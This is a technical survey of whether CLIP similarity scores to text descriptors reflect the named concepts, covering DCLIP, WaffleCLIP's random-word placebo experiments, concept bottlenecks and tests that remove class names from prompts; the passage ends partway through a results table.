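# Whether CLIP similarity scores to text concepts reflect the concepts they name

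## How CLIP scores a text against an image, and what the score is taken to show

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. For any image and any text, it produces a number, the CLIP score, which tends to be higher when the text fits the image. Because the text can be anything, researchers soon went beyond the names of objects. They score a photograph of a bird against "red beak" or "webbed feet" and take the score to measure the beak or the feet. Much of the work on explaining image classifiers depends on this interpretation, which could be wrong. The score for "red beak" might be high because the beak in the image is red, or only because the bird belongs to a species that people describe as red-beaked.

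### Two encoders and a cosine

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the web. They searched for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, a list built up from common words in English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP learned only from which text came with which image, without annotations marking parts such as beaks or feet.

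CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP). Its text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. The sum is the CLIP score, which equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some papers multiply it by 100.

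Training runs on batches of 32,768 pairs. In each batch CLIP scores every image against every text, which makes about a billion scores, and only 32,768 of them belong to true pairs. Write $a_{ij}$ for the score of image $i$ with text $j$. The training rule turns the scores of image $i$ into a probability for its true text,

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(a_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(a_{ij}/\tau)}$$

and adjusts both encoders to raise that probability. It does the same in the other direction, for each text over all the images, and gives the two directions equal weight. The number $\tau$, the temperature, sets how much a small difference in score counts. CLIP learns it during training: according to Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, it starts at 0.07 and settles at 0.01. At 0.01, tiny gaps matter a great deal. Suppose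 a photograph scores 0.30 with "A photo of a waffle." and 0.28 with "A photo of a pancake.", and those are the only candidates. The probabilities come out at 88% and 12%.

The same comparison can classify images without further training, so this use is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt for each class, scores the image against every prompt, and picks the class with the highest score. In 2021, the best CLIP model correctly classified 76.2% of images this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. This matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

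The wording of the prompt affects CLIP's accuracy. Given only the word "boxer", the text encoder cannot tell the dog from the athlete, and captions are rarely single words. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the name alone. They gained another 3.5 by prompt ensembling, which combined 80 templates with different words around the name, such as "big" in one and "small" in another. None of these templates describes what a particular class looks like.

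### Why only comparisons carry meaning

Adding 0.1 to both scores in the waffle example leaves the probabilities at 88% and 12%, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor. The same is true across a whole batch, so the training loss would not change if CLIP scored true pairs at 0.4 instead of 0.3 and false pairs also scored 0.1 higher.

*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) restates a theorem that makes the point exact. If training succeeded perfectly, the score of image $x$ with text $y$, after division by the temperature, would equal

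$$\ln \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + \Gamma$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is how often the image and the text occur together, $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are how often each occurs, and $\Gamma$ is an arbitrary constant.

The logarithm measures how much more often the text appears with this image than in general, not whether the text is true of the image. Most photographs of hens show two legs, but people who post hens probably mention legs no more often than anyone else does, so even a perfect CLIP could give "two legs" an unremarkable score. A photograph of a crow with its wings out of sight could score well for "black wings" if people who post crows often mention their wings.

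Real scores fall in a narrow range. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used the cosine to grade image captions and never saw a negative value; most fell between roughly 0 and 0.4. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore high, and does not mean "30% present". They multiplied the scores by 2.5 to spread them towards 1, which does not change how positive scores rank. One reason for the narrow range is that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in two separate regions, as *Mind the Gap* (2022) reported. Mager and colleagues attribute this separation to the training rule. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of altered views of the same handwritten digits. The two sets of vectors overlapped at the start, but training at a temperature of 0.01 immediately drove them apart.

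Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, ranked a large pool of prompt templates by how high they scored on ImageNet pictures. Four of the top ten contained the word "person", which has nothing to do with the classes. They suspect that words common in the training captions score high whatever the image, and that people in the background of test pictures add to the effect. To correct for this, they subtract from each text's score its average score over many images. Across single words, frequency and score were only weakly correlated (0.09), so the scores are still usable, but comparing two different texts on one image requires care. If "red beak" scores 0.27 and "long tail" scores 0.24 on the same photograph, the beak may be no easier to see than the tail. Comparing one text across two images avoids this problem,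 because any effect of the text alone is the same for both.

*Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) uses pairs of opposed prompts to compare highly ranked and poorly ranked images. It compares them separately within each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes because the baseline differs from class to class. Even so, the paper interprets the results only as contrasts between those particular prompts, "not as general measures of the corresponding attributes".

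SigLIP, a relative of CLIP introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), is trained to classify each image-text pair on its own as a match or not, with a learned scale and offset. Its scores therefore have an absolute level, unlike CLIP's, but it is still trained to predict whether the text came with the image.

### Descriptions in place of names

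Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, proposed to make CLIP look for features. Their method, which later papers call DCLIP, starts with a language model, GPT-3. For each class they asked it: "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?" For a lemur, GPT-3 listed items such as "long tail", "large eyes" and "clawed hands and feet". Each item is a descriptor. DCLIP joins it to the class name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", because descriptors are often relative to their class: a long tail on a mouse is shorter than a short tail on an elephant. The score of class $c$ for image $x$ is then the average

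$$S_c(x) = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of descriptors for the class and $a_k$ is the CLIP score of the image with the text that joins the name to descriptor number $k$. The class with the highest average wins.

The gains looked substantial at the time. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.46% to 62.97% with ViT-B/32, and from 72.97% to 76.16% with the largest CLIP model. The largest gain was 7.18 points, on satellite images. The gain on a test with 200 bird species was between 0.4 and 1.8 points depending on the model, though one might expect descriptions of beaks and wings to help most there.

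These figures compare DCLIP with the bare class name, which is a weak baseline. When Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, put "A photo of a" in front of both kinds of prompt, DCLIP's ImageNet gain with ViT-B/32 shrank to 1.1 points (from 62.01% to 63.12%). Random words gave much the same gain. With ViT-B/16, DCLIP's class-specific descriptors also did no better than the 80 handmade templates, which don't describe any class. Menon and Vondrick report 68.03% on ImageNet for DCLIP, and Allingham and colleagues report 68.57% for the templates. The two papers report nearly the same accuracy for the bare name, 64.05% and 64.18% respectively.

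Menon and Vondrick argued for DCLIP on grounds of explainability as well as accuracy, calling it "explainable by construction". Because the class score is an average over descriptors, they reasoned, a user can see which descriptors scored high and so learn why the model chose the class, for example that it chose "tiger" because it detected stripes. They added that when an image belongs to the class but lacks one of the features, that descriptor's score goes down. *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, 2024) makes a stronger claim about such averages, that a prediction "must be based in natural language attributes".

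The arithmetic supports less than this. Let $x$ now stand for the image vector and $t_k$ for the vector of the text with descriptor number $k$. Then

$$\frac{x \cdot t_1 + \cdots + x \cdot t_n}{n} \;=\; x \cdot \Big(\frac{t_1 + \cdots + t_n}{n}\Big)$$

so averaging the scores amounts to scoring the image once, against the average text. That is prompt ensembling, apart from a possible rescaling of the averaged vector. Menon and Vondrick acknowledge the kinship and reply that keeping the scores separate is what makes the prediction readable. But any ensemble splits up in this way. One could take the 80 handmade templates and report how much "A photo of a big waffle" contributed to the choice of "waffle", and nobody would conclude that CLIP had judged the waffle's size. The split shows how much each text contributed. It leaves open which part of the text did the work, and in DCLIP every text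 contains the class name. The bar charts that accompany the explanations have a further weakness, because they set different texts side by side on one image, which is the less safe kind of comparison.

As evidence about single descriptors, Menon and Vondrick showed example images with their bar charts. They also ran one test in which the class name could hardly help. They used descriptors to search a large image set for two things that became famous after CLIP's training, the game Wordle and the ship Ever Given. Their method found every picture of both, while CLIP with the name found none of the Wordle pictures and one in ten of the Ever Given pictures. This is evidence that descriptions can carry information, though it comes from only two classes.

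They reported failures too. "Lion, which has tawny or golden fur" brought up two Chow Chow dogs among its top ten images, and "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" tended to bring up stock photos. GPT-3, given only the class name, described a wasp for the Vespa scooter. Han, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Visual Explainers*, give a subtler case: the descriptor "short stubby beak" for the Cactus Wren, whose beak is curved and rather long. If CLIP measured beaks, that descriptor should count against the correct class.

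### Concept bottlenecks

The idea that DCLIP can explain its predictions comes from an older design, the concept bottleneck. This is a classifier that first scores an image on each concept in a named list, then predicts the class from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built one for birds in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). It predicts 112 attributes from a photograph, such as wing colour and beak shape, and uses them to predict which of 200 species the bird belongs to. A user who sees that the model has got the wing colour wrong can correct that value and see how the species prediction changes. Their best version got about 3% of the attributes and 20% of the species wrong, compared with 17.5% of the species for a standard network trained without the concepts.

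The original concept bottleneck design needs human labels for every concept, which are expensive. CLIP seems to make these labels unnecessary. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) explain in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* that several popular methods take the concept values from the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and a text describing the concept. Any error in the CLIP score as a measure of "red beak" then carries over to the bottleneck unit named "red beak".

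### Three claims that need separate tests

People who say that CLIP "uses concepts" may mean any of three things.

- **The detection claim:** the score tells whether this image shows the concept.
- **The meaning claim:** the concept's meaning is what improves or drives the class prediction.
- **The naming claim:** a unit in a bottleneck deserves the name it carries.

CLIP can detect a feature even when the meaning of its description doesn't help classify the image, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose, for example, that CLIP detected black wings perfectly and the task were to tell crows from ravens. "Black wings" would score high for both birds, so it could not help to choose between them. If the classifier got the answer right, it would be because of the words "crow" and "raven" in the prompts.

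Suppose the task is to tell crows from gulls, and "black wings" scores high on any photograph of a crow, even a rare white one, because CLIP has learned to associate the phrase with crows. The phrase helps to pick the right class, and its meaning matters, because replacing it with "yellow wings" would remove the benefit. But the white crow scores high even though its wings aren't black, so a phrase's meaning can help classification even when its score doesn't reliably detect the feature it names.

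The labels in the bird data hide this second case. Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species, so that if more than half of the crows had black wings, all crows were labelled as having black wings. Under these labels, a network that merely recognised the species and looked up its usual attributes would seem to detect wing colour. A test of detection needs images of the same class that differ in the concept. Testing the meaning claim requires changing the words and checking whether accuracy changes.

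The claim that a unit represents the concept it is named after requires more than accurate concept or class predictions. Debole and colleagues describe a bottleneck that wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to tell male from female celebrities, so the class is right but the explanation is false. A unit may also agree with its labels and still encode something extra. In another of their illustrations, the unit for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team in the picture, which helps the model predict "male". This is information leakage, and concept accuracy and class accuracy can both remain high despite it. Human labels don't guarantee that a unit represents the named concept either. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) examined bottlenecks of the original kind, with concepts defined in advance by experts, and found that the units did not correspond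 to anything meaningful in the image.

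## Replacing the descriptions with random words

Roth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a descriptor's meaning helps CLIP by replacing the descriptor with random text as a control. They kept the class name, the surrounding sentence and the averaging over several prompts. If "a round shape" helps because waffles are round, then "jmhj, !J#m" should not help.

They had reason to suspect the descriptors, because GPT-3 had given some classes features that rarely occur together, such as "steamed" and "fried", and features that no photograph can show, such as "a sour and spicy smell". It listed "webbed feet" for Peking duck, the dish. The supplement includes stranger examples from a dataset of aircraft models. The descriptors give the Airbus A300 "two lens ports" and "a mode dial", which are parts of a camera, and describe the Tornado, a fighter jet, as a "dark, rotating funnel-shaped cloud".

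### From shared descriptors to nonsense

Roth and colleagues removed the descriptions' meaning in two steps. First they pooled all of GPT-3's descriptors for a dataset, drew a small random set the size of the average DCLIP list, and attached that same set to every class. The phrases were still English, but they no longer distinguished one class from another.

The second step, WaffleCLIP, dropped English phrases. Each class got 30 prompts of the form "A photo of a waffle, which has ...", 15 ending in random words ("foot loud") and 15 in random characters. These random endings were about as long as the dataset's class names and were the same for every class. Roth and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven random seeds and averaged the results.

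The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, over eight datasets: two ImageNet test sets and one each of birds, satellite images, places, food, pets and textures. The columns are three versions of CLIP, of which ViT-L/14 is the most accurate.

| Text added to the class name | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 57.34 | 67.34 | 52.51 |
| GPT-3 descriptors for each class (DCLIP) | 58.56 | 69.14 | 54.77 |
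| One random set of descriptors for all classes | 58.16 | 68.80 | 54.71 |
| The same, with twice as many descriptors | 58.29 | 69.18 | 55.02 |
| Random words and characters (WaffleCLIP) | 58.57 | 68.95 | 54.20 |

With ViT-B/32, real descriptors added 1.22 points and nonsense ones added 1.23. Roth and colleagues concluded that the role of the descriptors' meaning "is likely overestimated".

The tie is less exact than it looks because the average depends heavily on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset with erratic results. WaffleCLIP's accuracy there with ViT-B/32 ranged from 42.2% to 45.7% depending only on the seed, according to the result files that Roth (2023) released with the code. Without EuroSAT, random strings produced about 87% of DCLIP's gain with ViT-B/32 and 86% with ResNet50, but only 66% with ViT-L/14. That shortfall comes from two datasets. On textures, real descriptors reached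 56.60% and random strings 53.94%. On pets, real descriptors reached 93.89%, while random strings reached 91.98%, which is below plain CLIP's 93.30%. Random strings therefore reproduce most of the gain, but real descriptors still do better on a few datasets.

ViT-B/32 scored about the same with random words alone (58.18%) as with random characters alone (58.59%). The type of random text mattered more for ViT-L/14, which scored 68.02% with characters alone, a gain less than half as large as the mixture's.

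Results on three further datasets were mixed. On flowers, random strings scored 66.27% and real descriptors 64.01%. On aircraft, real descriptors scored higher, at 26.94% to 25.66%, even though they mentioned lens ports. On car models, DCLIP scored 1.46 points below plain CLIP, while WaffleCLIP scored slightly above it. Roth and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 gave several BMW models much the same generic description, which made their text vectors too similar.

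### Why averaging over nonsense can help

It seems odd that "foot loud" helps at all. Roth and colleagues say that averaging over varied prompts gives a more robust estimate of what the class name means, and Han and colleagues argue that it reduces noise in the class-name vector. Neither paper derives this, so the account below is a reconstruction that goes beyond what either paper shows.

Since averaging the scores amounts to scoring the image against the average text, all that matters is where each class's mean vector ends up. Write $t_{c,k}$ for the vector of class $c$ in wording $k$, and split it into three parts:

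$$t_{c,k} = m_c + b_k + e_{c,k}$$

Here $m_c$ is what all wordings of the class have in common, $b_k$ is the shift that wording $k$ causes in every class alike, and $e_{c,k}$ is whatever remains, peculiar to that class in that wording. With $n$ wordings, the difference between the scores of classes $c$ and $d$ for an image vector $x$ is

$$S_c(x) - S_d(x) = x \cdot (m_c - m_d) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x \cdot (e_{c,k} - e_{d,k})$$

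The shift $b_k$ cancels out. "Foot loud" may raise or lower the scores, but it does so equally for all classes and cannot change their ranking. The remaining difference between classes comes from their shared parts, plus an average of errors. If the errors are independent across wordings, their average shrinks with the square root of $n$, so 30 wordings make it about 5.5 times smaller.

Suppose the shared parts of the prompts put a photograph of a waffle 0.005 closer to "waffle" than to "pancake", and the wording of a single prompt typically shifts this difference by 0.008. One prompt will often misclassify the photograph. If the errors are independent, averaging over 30 prompts reduces the typical shift to about 0.0015, and the photograph is usually classified correctly. The ordinary prompt "A photo of a waffle." has this kind of error too, and averaging improves on it by making the error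 smaller. Real errors are not fully independent because the prompts share most of their words, so averaging cannot remove all of the error.

If this account is right, the first few prompts should bring most of the benefit, and they do. One pair of strings was enough to beat plain CLIP, and 4 to 15 pairs gave competitive accuracy.

This explanation also predicts that random text should do worse when each class gets its own, because the shifts then differ between classes and no longer cancel. When Roth and colleagues gave every class its own random draw from the pool of descriptors, accuracy with ViT-B/32 was 56.82%, below plain CLIP, whereas one shared draw of the same size gave 58.16%. The phrases were equally irrelevant in both cases. With five times as many descriptors per class, accuracy with separate draws rose to 58.02%, as expected if the uneven shifts average out. The other two versions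 of CLIP show the same pattern.

Roth and colleagues also tried adding noise to the finished text vector instead of changing the prompt, drawing 30 vectors scattered around the one for "A photo of a {label}." Slight noise reproduced plain CLIP's accuracy, stronger noise lowered it, and no level brought a notable gain. The reconstruction explains this result. Vectors scattered evenly around a point average back to that point, so their mean still carries the error of the original wording, plus a little leftover noise. Errors can offset one another only if they differ, as they do when reworded prompts go through the text encoder.

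Averaging also helps with meaningful text and with models other than CLIP. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested SigLIP 2, a 2025 successor to SigLIP, with seven templates and the class name alone. Averaging all eight gave 85.09% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.53% for the best single template. Even templates that did poorly alone improved the average, including "a origami {class name}", which scored 79.94%.

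A template's meaning is a poor guide to its accuracy. For the class "polecat", the origami template was right 84% of the time and the next best template 52%, although ImageNet contains no origami polecats. But only 32% of the images labelled "polecat" have the correct label, so odd wordings may do well on this class for reasons unrelated to polecats.

Averaging also has limits. When Allingham and colleagues added templates from a large pool, starting with those best suited to the dataset, accuracy dropped once they included irrelevant ones, unless those had very small weights. A template like "a example of a person practicing {}" probably changes the meaning of some class names more than others, and averaging does not remove that kind of error.

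### Checks on the result

Roth and colleagues reasoned that if descriptors were evidence for a class, the best-matching descriptor of each class should do about as well as the average of all of them. When they scored each class by its best-matching descriptor instead of the average, accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.01%. Volkov and colleagues saw a similar drop with SigLIP 2, from 85.09% to 83.87%, when they assigned each image to the class of its nearest prompt.

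This is good evidence for averaging but weaker evidence against the descriptors. Taking the maximum loses the benefit of averaging and favours the text whose score is most inflated by error, so it could fail even if CLIP's scores reflected what the descriptors mean. On pets, however, the maximum did better than the mean, 88.03% against 86.54%.

The comparison with handmade templates is better controlled, because Roth and colleagues drew 30 at random from the usual 80 to match WaffleCLIP's number of prompts. Average accuracy over the eleven datasets was 55.58% with the templates and 56.31% with the random strings. One possible reason is that WaffleCLIP always keeps the words "A photo of a", while some of the templates mention a tattoo or a video game. On the pets dataset, the templates did worse than the plain prompt.

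They also tried three test sets whose images depart from ordinary ImageNet photographs, all with ViT-B/32.

| Test set | Plain CLIP | DCLIP | WaffleCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 65.97 | 65.12 | 67.31 |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 40.73 | 41.09 | 42.00 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) | 29.63 | 29.19 | 31.52 |

Random strings helped on all three, while real descriptors hurt on two. GPT-3's descriptors say how a thing usually looks, including colours and textures that are missing from a sketch, whereas random strings don't describe any appearance that the image could fail to match.

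### Where meaning still shows

Some of the results depend on what the words mean. This was clearest when Roth and colleagues gave each class the complete descriptor list of another class, so that "forest" might receive the list for "lake". Accuracy with ViT-B/32 fell to 55.03%, 3.5 points below DCLIP and 2.3 below plain CLIP. Accuracy with the other two versions also fell below that of plain CLIP.

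Part of this drop would occur even with meaningless text, since any text that differs between classes shifts them unevenly, and separate random draws lowered accuracy to 56.82%. But swapping the lists lowered accuracy by nearly two points more, probably because the phrases in one list belong together and often contain keywords of their original class, so pictures of lakes start to match the prompts for "forest". If the text encoder ignored the meaning of descriptors, a swapped list would lower accuracy no more than a random one.

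On birds, however, swapping descriptors between species barely changed accuracy, which was 52.52% with another species' descriptors and 52.47% with the right ones. The difference was also within 0.1 points for the other two versions of CLIP. The lists for different birds may be so similar that a swapped list is often roughly accurate. Still, this is the paper's strongest evidence against the idea that the descriptors let CLIP tell species apart by features such as beaks and wings.

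Shuffling the words among the descriptors of a class gives a less clear result. Accuracy with ViT-B/32 was 57.55%, which keeps only 0.2 of the 1.2 points DCLIP gained over plain CLIP, although Roth and colleagues describe it as approaching DCLIP. ResNet50 kept about 80% of its gain. The loss might come from broken phrases or, again, from text that differs between classes, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

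Real descriptors also change more predictions than random strings do. On EuroSAT and on food images, DCLIP switched far more predictions than WaffleCLIP did, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, yet its final accuracy was lower. So the descriptors do affect the classification, but much of the effect cancels out, as one would expect if some descriptors fit the images and others describe cameras.

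Broad category words improved accuracy more than detailed descriptions did. Roth and colleagues asked GPT-3 what the class names of a dataset had in common and added the answer to the prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." This gave a usable word for five of the eight datasets. With a single prompt per class, it raised plain CLIP's average accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96%, a larger gain than DCLIP's. The largest gain was on EuroSAT, where accuracy rose from 40.78% to 48.86% with "land use" added.

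That figure is weak evidence for meaning, because calling the satellite images "food" gave 47.81%, or seven of the eight points. The results on pets and food are stronger evidence. On pets, "breed" gave 86.73%, and each of the four wrong words did worse than no category at all. On food, the right word gave 84.66% and the wrong ones gave between 79.41% and 83.35%. The right word probably helps by clarifying what a class name refers to. For example, "breed" helps the text encoder interpret "boxer" as a dog. This does use the word's meaning, but only to clarify the class name, so it does not show whether CLIP can see a feature in the picture.

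Roth and colleagues also combined random strings with real descriptors, and took the result as a sign that the two complement each other. They compare 58.57% for random strings alone with 60.21% for the combination, a gain of 1.64 points. But the combination also includes the category words, so it should be compared with random strings plus category words. The paper reports 59.47% for those, which reduces the gain to 0.74 points. Even this is probably too high, because the paper's figures for the individual datasets average 59.68%, not 59.47%. Using that average, the gain is about half a point, most of it from EuroSAT.

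Roth and colleagues report the same comparison for the other two versions in their supplement. The gain is again about half a point, from 69.12% to 69.65% for ViT-L/14 and from 55.24% to 55.75% for ResNet50. The result files that Roth released also allow a comparison without category words. Replacing about half of the random strings with real descriptors, while keeping the total number of prompts the same, added 0.35 points with ViT-B/32, 0.6 with ViT-L/14 and 0.9 with ResNet50. The gain from real descriptors is therefore small, but it appears in all three models.

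### Replies since 2023

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) give the most direct rebuttal in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*. They accept that much of the usual gain may be an averaging effect, but argue that well-chosen descriptions do help. Their method uses the class names to find the three most likely classes for an image, then picks from a large pool the descriptions that score higher on sample images of one of these classes than on images of the others.

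Only five descriptions per class, chosen from DCLIP's own pool and used with the class name in every prompt, gave 55.89% accuracy on birds, compared with 52.38% for WaffleCLIP. On textures, they gave 48.83%, compared with WaffleCLIP's 43.16%. These differences are much larger than the one that the placebo test explained away. On ImageNet, however, the chosen descriptions gave 61.59%, below both WaffleCLIP (63.31%) and plain CLIP (61.87%).

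The comparison is not quite even, because the method uses labelled images to select descriptions and WaffleCLIP uses none. A description can be selected because it scores higher on the right images, even if it isn't true of them. Ma and colleagues checked this with a variant in which only one prompt per class keeps the class name. On flowers, selecting from a random pool gave 66.12% accuracy, almost the same as selecting from DCLIP's pool (66.37%), while DCLIP's original lists gave 62.97%. On birds, the random pool gave only about a quarter of the improvement that DCLIP's pool did. So selecting with labelled images can improve accuracy even when the text was not written for the task, but on birds the content of the descriptions seems to matter.

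Their rerun of DCLIP also found a gain of only 0.35 points over plain CLIP on ImageNet with ViT-B/32, where Roth and colleagues had found 1.11. On textures, DCLIP now did worse than plain CLIP. The original effect is fragile, since differences in setup between two research groups can evidently change the result by as much as the effect itself.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, repeated the placebo test with ViT-L/14 on two bird datasets and CIFAR-100, a set of small images of everyday things. Random descriptors again gave accuracy comparable to real ones. They then removed the class names and represented each image by its scores on all the texts. For each image, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours in this representation were also its neighbours in DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. The overlap was much lower for random texts than for GPT-3's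 descriptions, and highest for class names. Real descriptors therefore carry information about images that is missed by measuring accuracy with the class names included. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because a set of texts shared by all classes contains fewer distinct texts than one written class by class, which may itself lower the overlap.

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) agreed with the placebo result in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*. With ResNet50 and the class name in every prompt, GPT-3's descriptors scored 59.47% on ImageNet, and attributes they selected by looking at images scored 59.53% with five per class. Using 100 attributes per class raised accuracy to 60.80%, but averaging over more prompts would produce such a rise anyway. They don't base their argument on these figures because, when the class name is in the prompt, much of any descriptor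 method's gain comes from prompt ensembling.

### What the class name hides

The class name also limits the placebo test. With ViT-B/32, plain CLIP reached 57.34% using the name and no descriptor, so the test concerns only the further gain of 1.22 points. There is good evidence that averaging accounts for most of that gain and meaning for a small part.

The detection claim remains open, because CLIP's vector for "waffle" may already reflect what waffles look like, whether or not its vector for "a grid pattern" reflects grid patterns. Measuring a descriptor's own contribution requires scoring it without the class name. When Gare and colleagues did this with GPT-3's descriptors, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.5% to 15.5%.

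## Removing the class name from the prompt

Gare and colleagues tested the descriptors alone by shortening DCLIP's prompts from "waffle, which has a round shape" to "a round shape" and averaging the scores over each class's list as before. With the ResNet50 version of CLIP, this lowered ImageNet accuracy from 59.47% to 15.50%. Removing the descriptors and keeping the name lowered it only to 55.31%.

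### What an accuracy of 15.5% means

Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the descriptors clearly carry information about the class. How well CLIP detects the features is harder to judge from this figure, because many of these lists would not let even a perfect detector identify the class. Dozens of ImageNet classes are dog breeds, for example, and "four legs" fits all of them. If six or seven classes fitted every picture equally well and a perfect detector picked one of them at random, it would be right about 15.5% of the time. Gare and colleagues accept that a few shared attributes cannot fully separate 1,000 classes, but they did not calculate what a perfect detector would score with these lists.

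Accuracy could also be low for reasons unrelated to detection. Some descriptors, such as "long tail", are relative to their class and lose meaning without its name. Some phrases also score higher than others on average across images, so a class with high-scoring phrases will be predicted too often. Allingham and colleagues correct for this, but Gare and colleagues average the raw cosines.

The figure could also overstate detection, because a phrase can help find the right class even when the picture doesn't show the feature, as with "black wings" and the white crow.

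### Birds, where the ceiling is known

Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues (2022), in *VL-Taboo*, had already measured what perfect detection would achieve, on a dataset of 200 bird species. Annotators had marked which of 312 attributes each photograph shows. For each photograph, the prompt for the right species listed attributes marked in that very picture, as in "a photo of a bird that has head pattern crested". The prompts for the other 199 species listed attributes typical of those species. The ceiling is the accuracy of a classifier that knows exactly which attributes the picture shows. These are the results in per cent for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, where guessing would give 0.5%:

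| Attributes in each prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.56 | 3.06 | 3.43 | 4.60 | 5.10 |
| Ceiling | 2.68 | 11.42 | 31.14 | 74.00 | 91.27 |

With one attribute, even the highest possible accuracy is very low, because many species share any single attribute. Seven attributes are almost enough to identify the species, yet CLIP is only twice as accurate with seven as with one.

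Gare and colleagues attribute the collapse on ImageNet to the way the descriptors were made. GPT-3 received only the class name, so it described a typical waffle or strawberry rather than the one in the picture. But the bird attributes came from people looking at the photograph, and CLIP still did badly with them, so better descriptions would not have been enough, at least on birds.

Ma and colleagues object that Vogel and colleagues put all the attributes into one long prompt, which lowers performance. CLIP turns such a prompt into a single vector, so the test measures both how well CLIP detects each of the seven attributes and how well it combines them. DCLIP avoids this problem by scoring its descriptors separately, but without the species names its accuracy on the same birds is no better. When Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed the names from DCLIP's prompts in *PEEB*, accuracy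 fell from 53.78% to 5.89%.

Vogel and colleagues also tested 50 kinds of animal, where CLIP did much better, reaching 39.77% with 19 attributes per prompt. The animal dataset lists attributes only for whole classes, so they used CLIP's own scores to decide which attributes each picture shows, and this makes CLIP look better than it is. With one attribute, CLIP scored 9.98%, above the supposed ceiling of 9.41%.

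Another test compared two prompts, one with the right species and seven wrong attributes, the other with a wrong species and seven right attributes. CLIP gave the prompt with the right species the higher score 97.8% of the time. Most class names probably appeared often in CLIP's training data. In LAION-400M, a public dataset assembled to resemble that data, most ImageNet class names occur between 100 and 100,000 times.

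However, the class name helps only if CLIP can match it to the right images. When Pham and colleagues replaced common species names with scientific ones, such as "Painted Bunting" with "Passerina ciris", plain CLIP's accuracy fell from 52.02% to 5.95%. DCLIP's accuracy fell to 7.66%, so adding descriptors to the scientific names helped a little.

Pham and colleagues tested DCLIP after giving each species descriptors that belong to other species. When the prompts included the species names, this lowered accuracy from 53.78% to 52.88%, which they cite as evidence that descriptors play a minimal role. Without the names, it lowered accuracy from 5.89% to 0.59%, which is close to guessing. The content of the descriptors therefore does matter once the name is removed, though descriptors contribute far less than a name would.

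Pham and colleagues then built a classifier, PEEB, that never uses class names. It finds 12 parts of the bird in the picture, compares each with a GPT-4 description of that part, and adds up the 12 scores. Its accuracy on the same birds was 64.33%, and 0.88% when the descriptions were shuffled. So descriptions written without looking at any picture can be enough to tell species apart, if a model has learned to use them. But PEEB trained on other photographs of these same species, paired with the same descriptions, so it may partly have learned which description goes with which species without using what the words mean. Shuffling would lower its accuracy just as much in that case. One example suggests that PEEB does use the meaning of the words. It mistook an Eastern Bluebird, a species outside its list of 200, for an Indigo Bunting. The researchers added the bluebird by copying the bunting's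 descriptions and rewriting those for the throat and wings, and PEEB then classified the picture correctly.

### Choosing descriptors by looking at images

Gare and colleagues tried to improve the descriptors by using labelled pictures to decide which phrases go with which class. CLIP itself stays unchanged. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a pool of short phrases, remove any that contain a class name, and encode each phrase alone.
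2. Score every labelled training picture against every phrase, so that each picture becomes a list of scores.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the class from these lists. For each class it learns one weight per phrase, which is large if a high score for that phrase favours the class.
4. Keep the five phrases with the largest weights for each class.
5. Classify a new picture by averaging its scores with each class's five phrases and choosing the highest average.

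They applied this to GPT-3's descriptors and to a larger pool from two datasets of visual attributes. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and two of the shifted test sets.

| Prompts | ImageNet | Sketches | Paintings, toys and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 55.31 | 31.58 | 58.10 |
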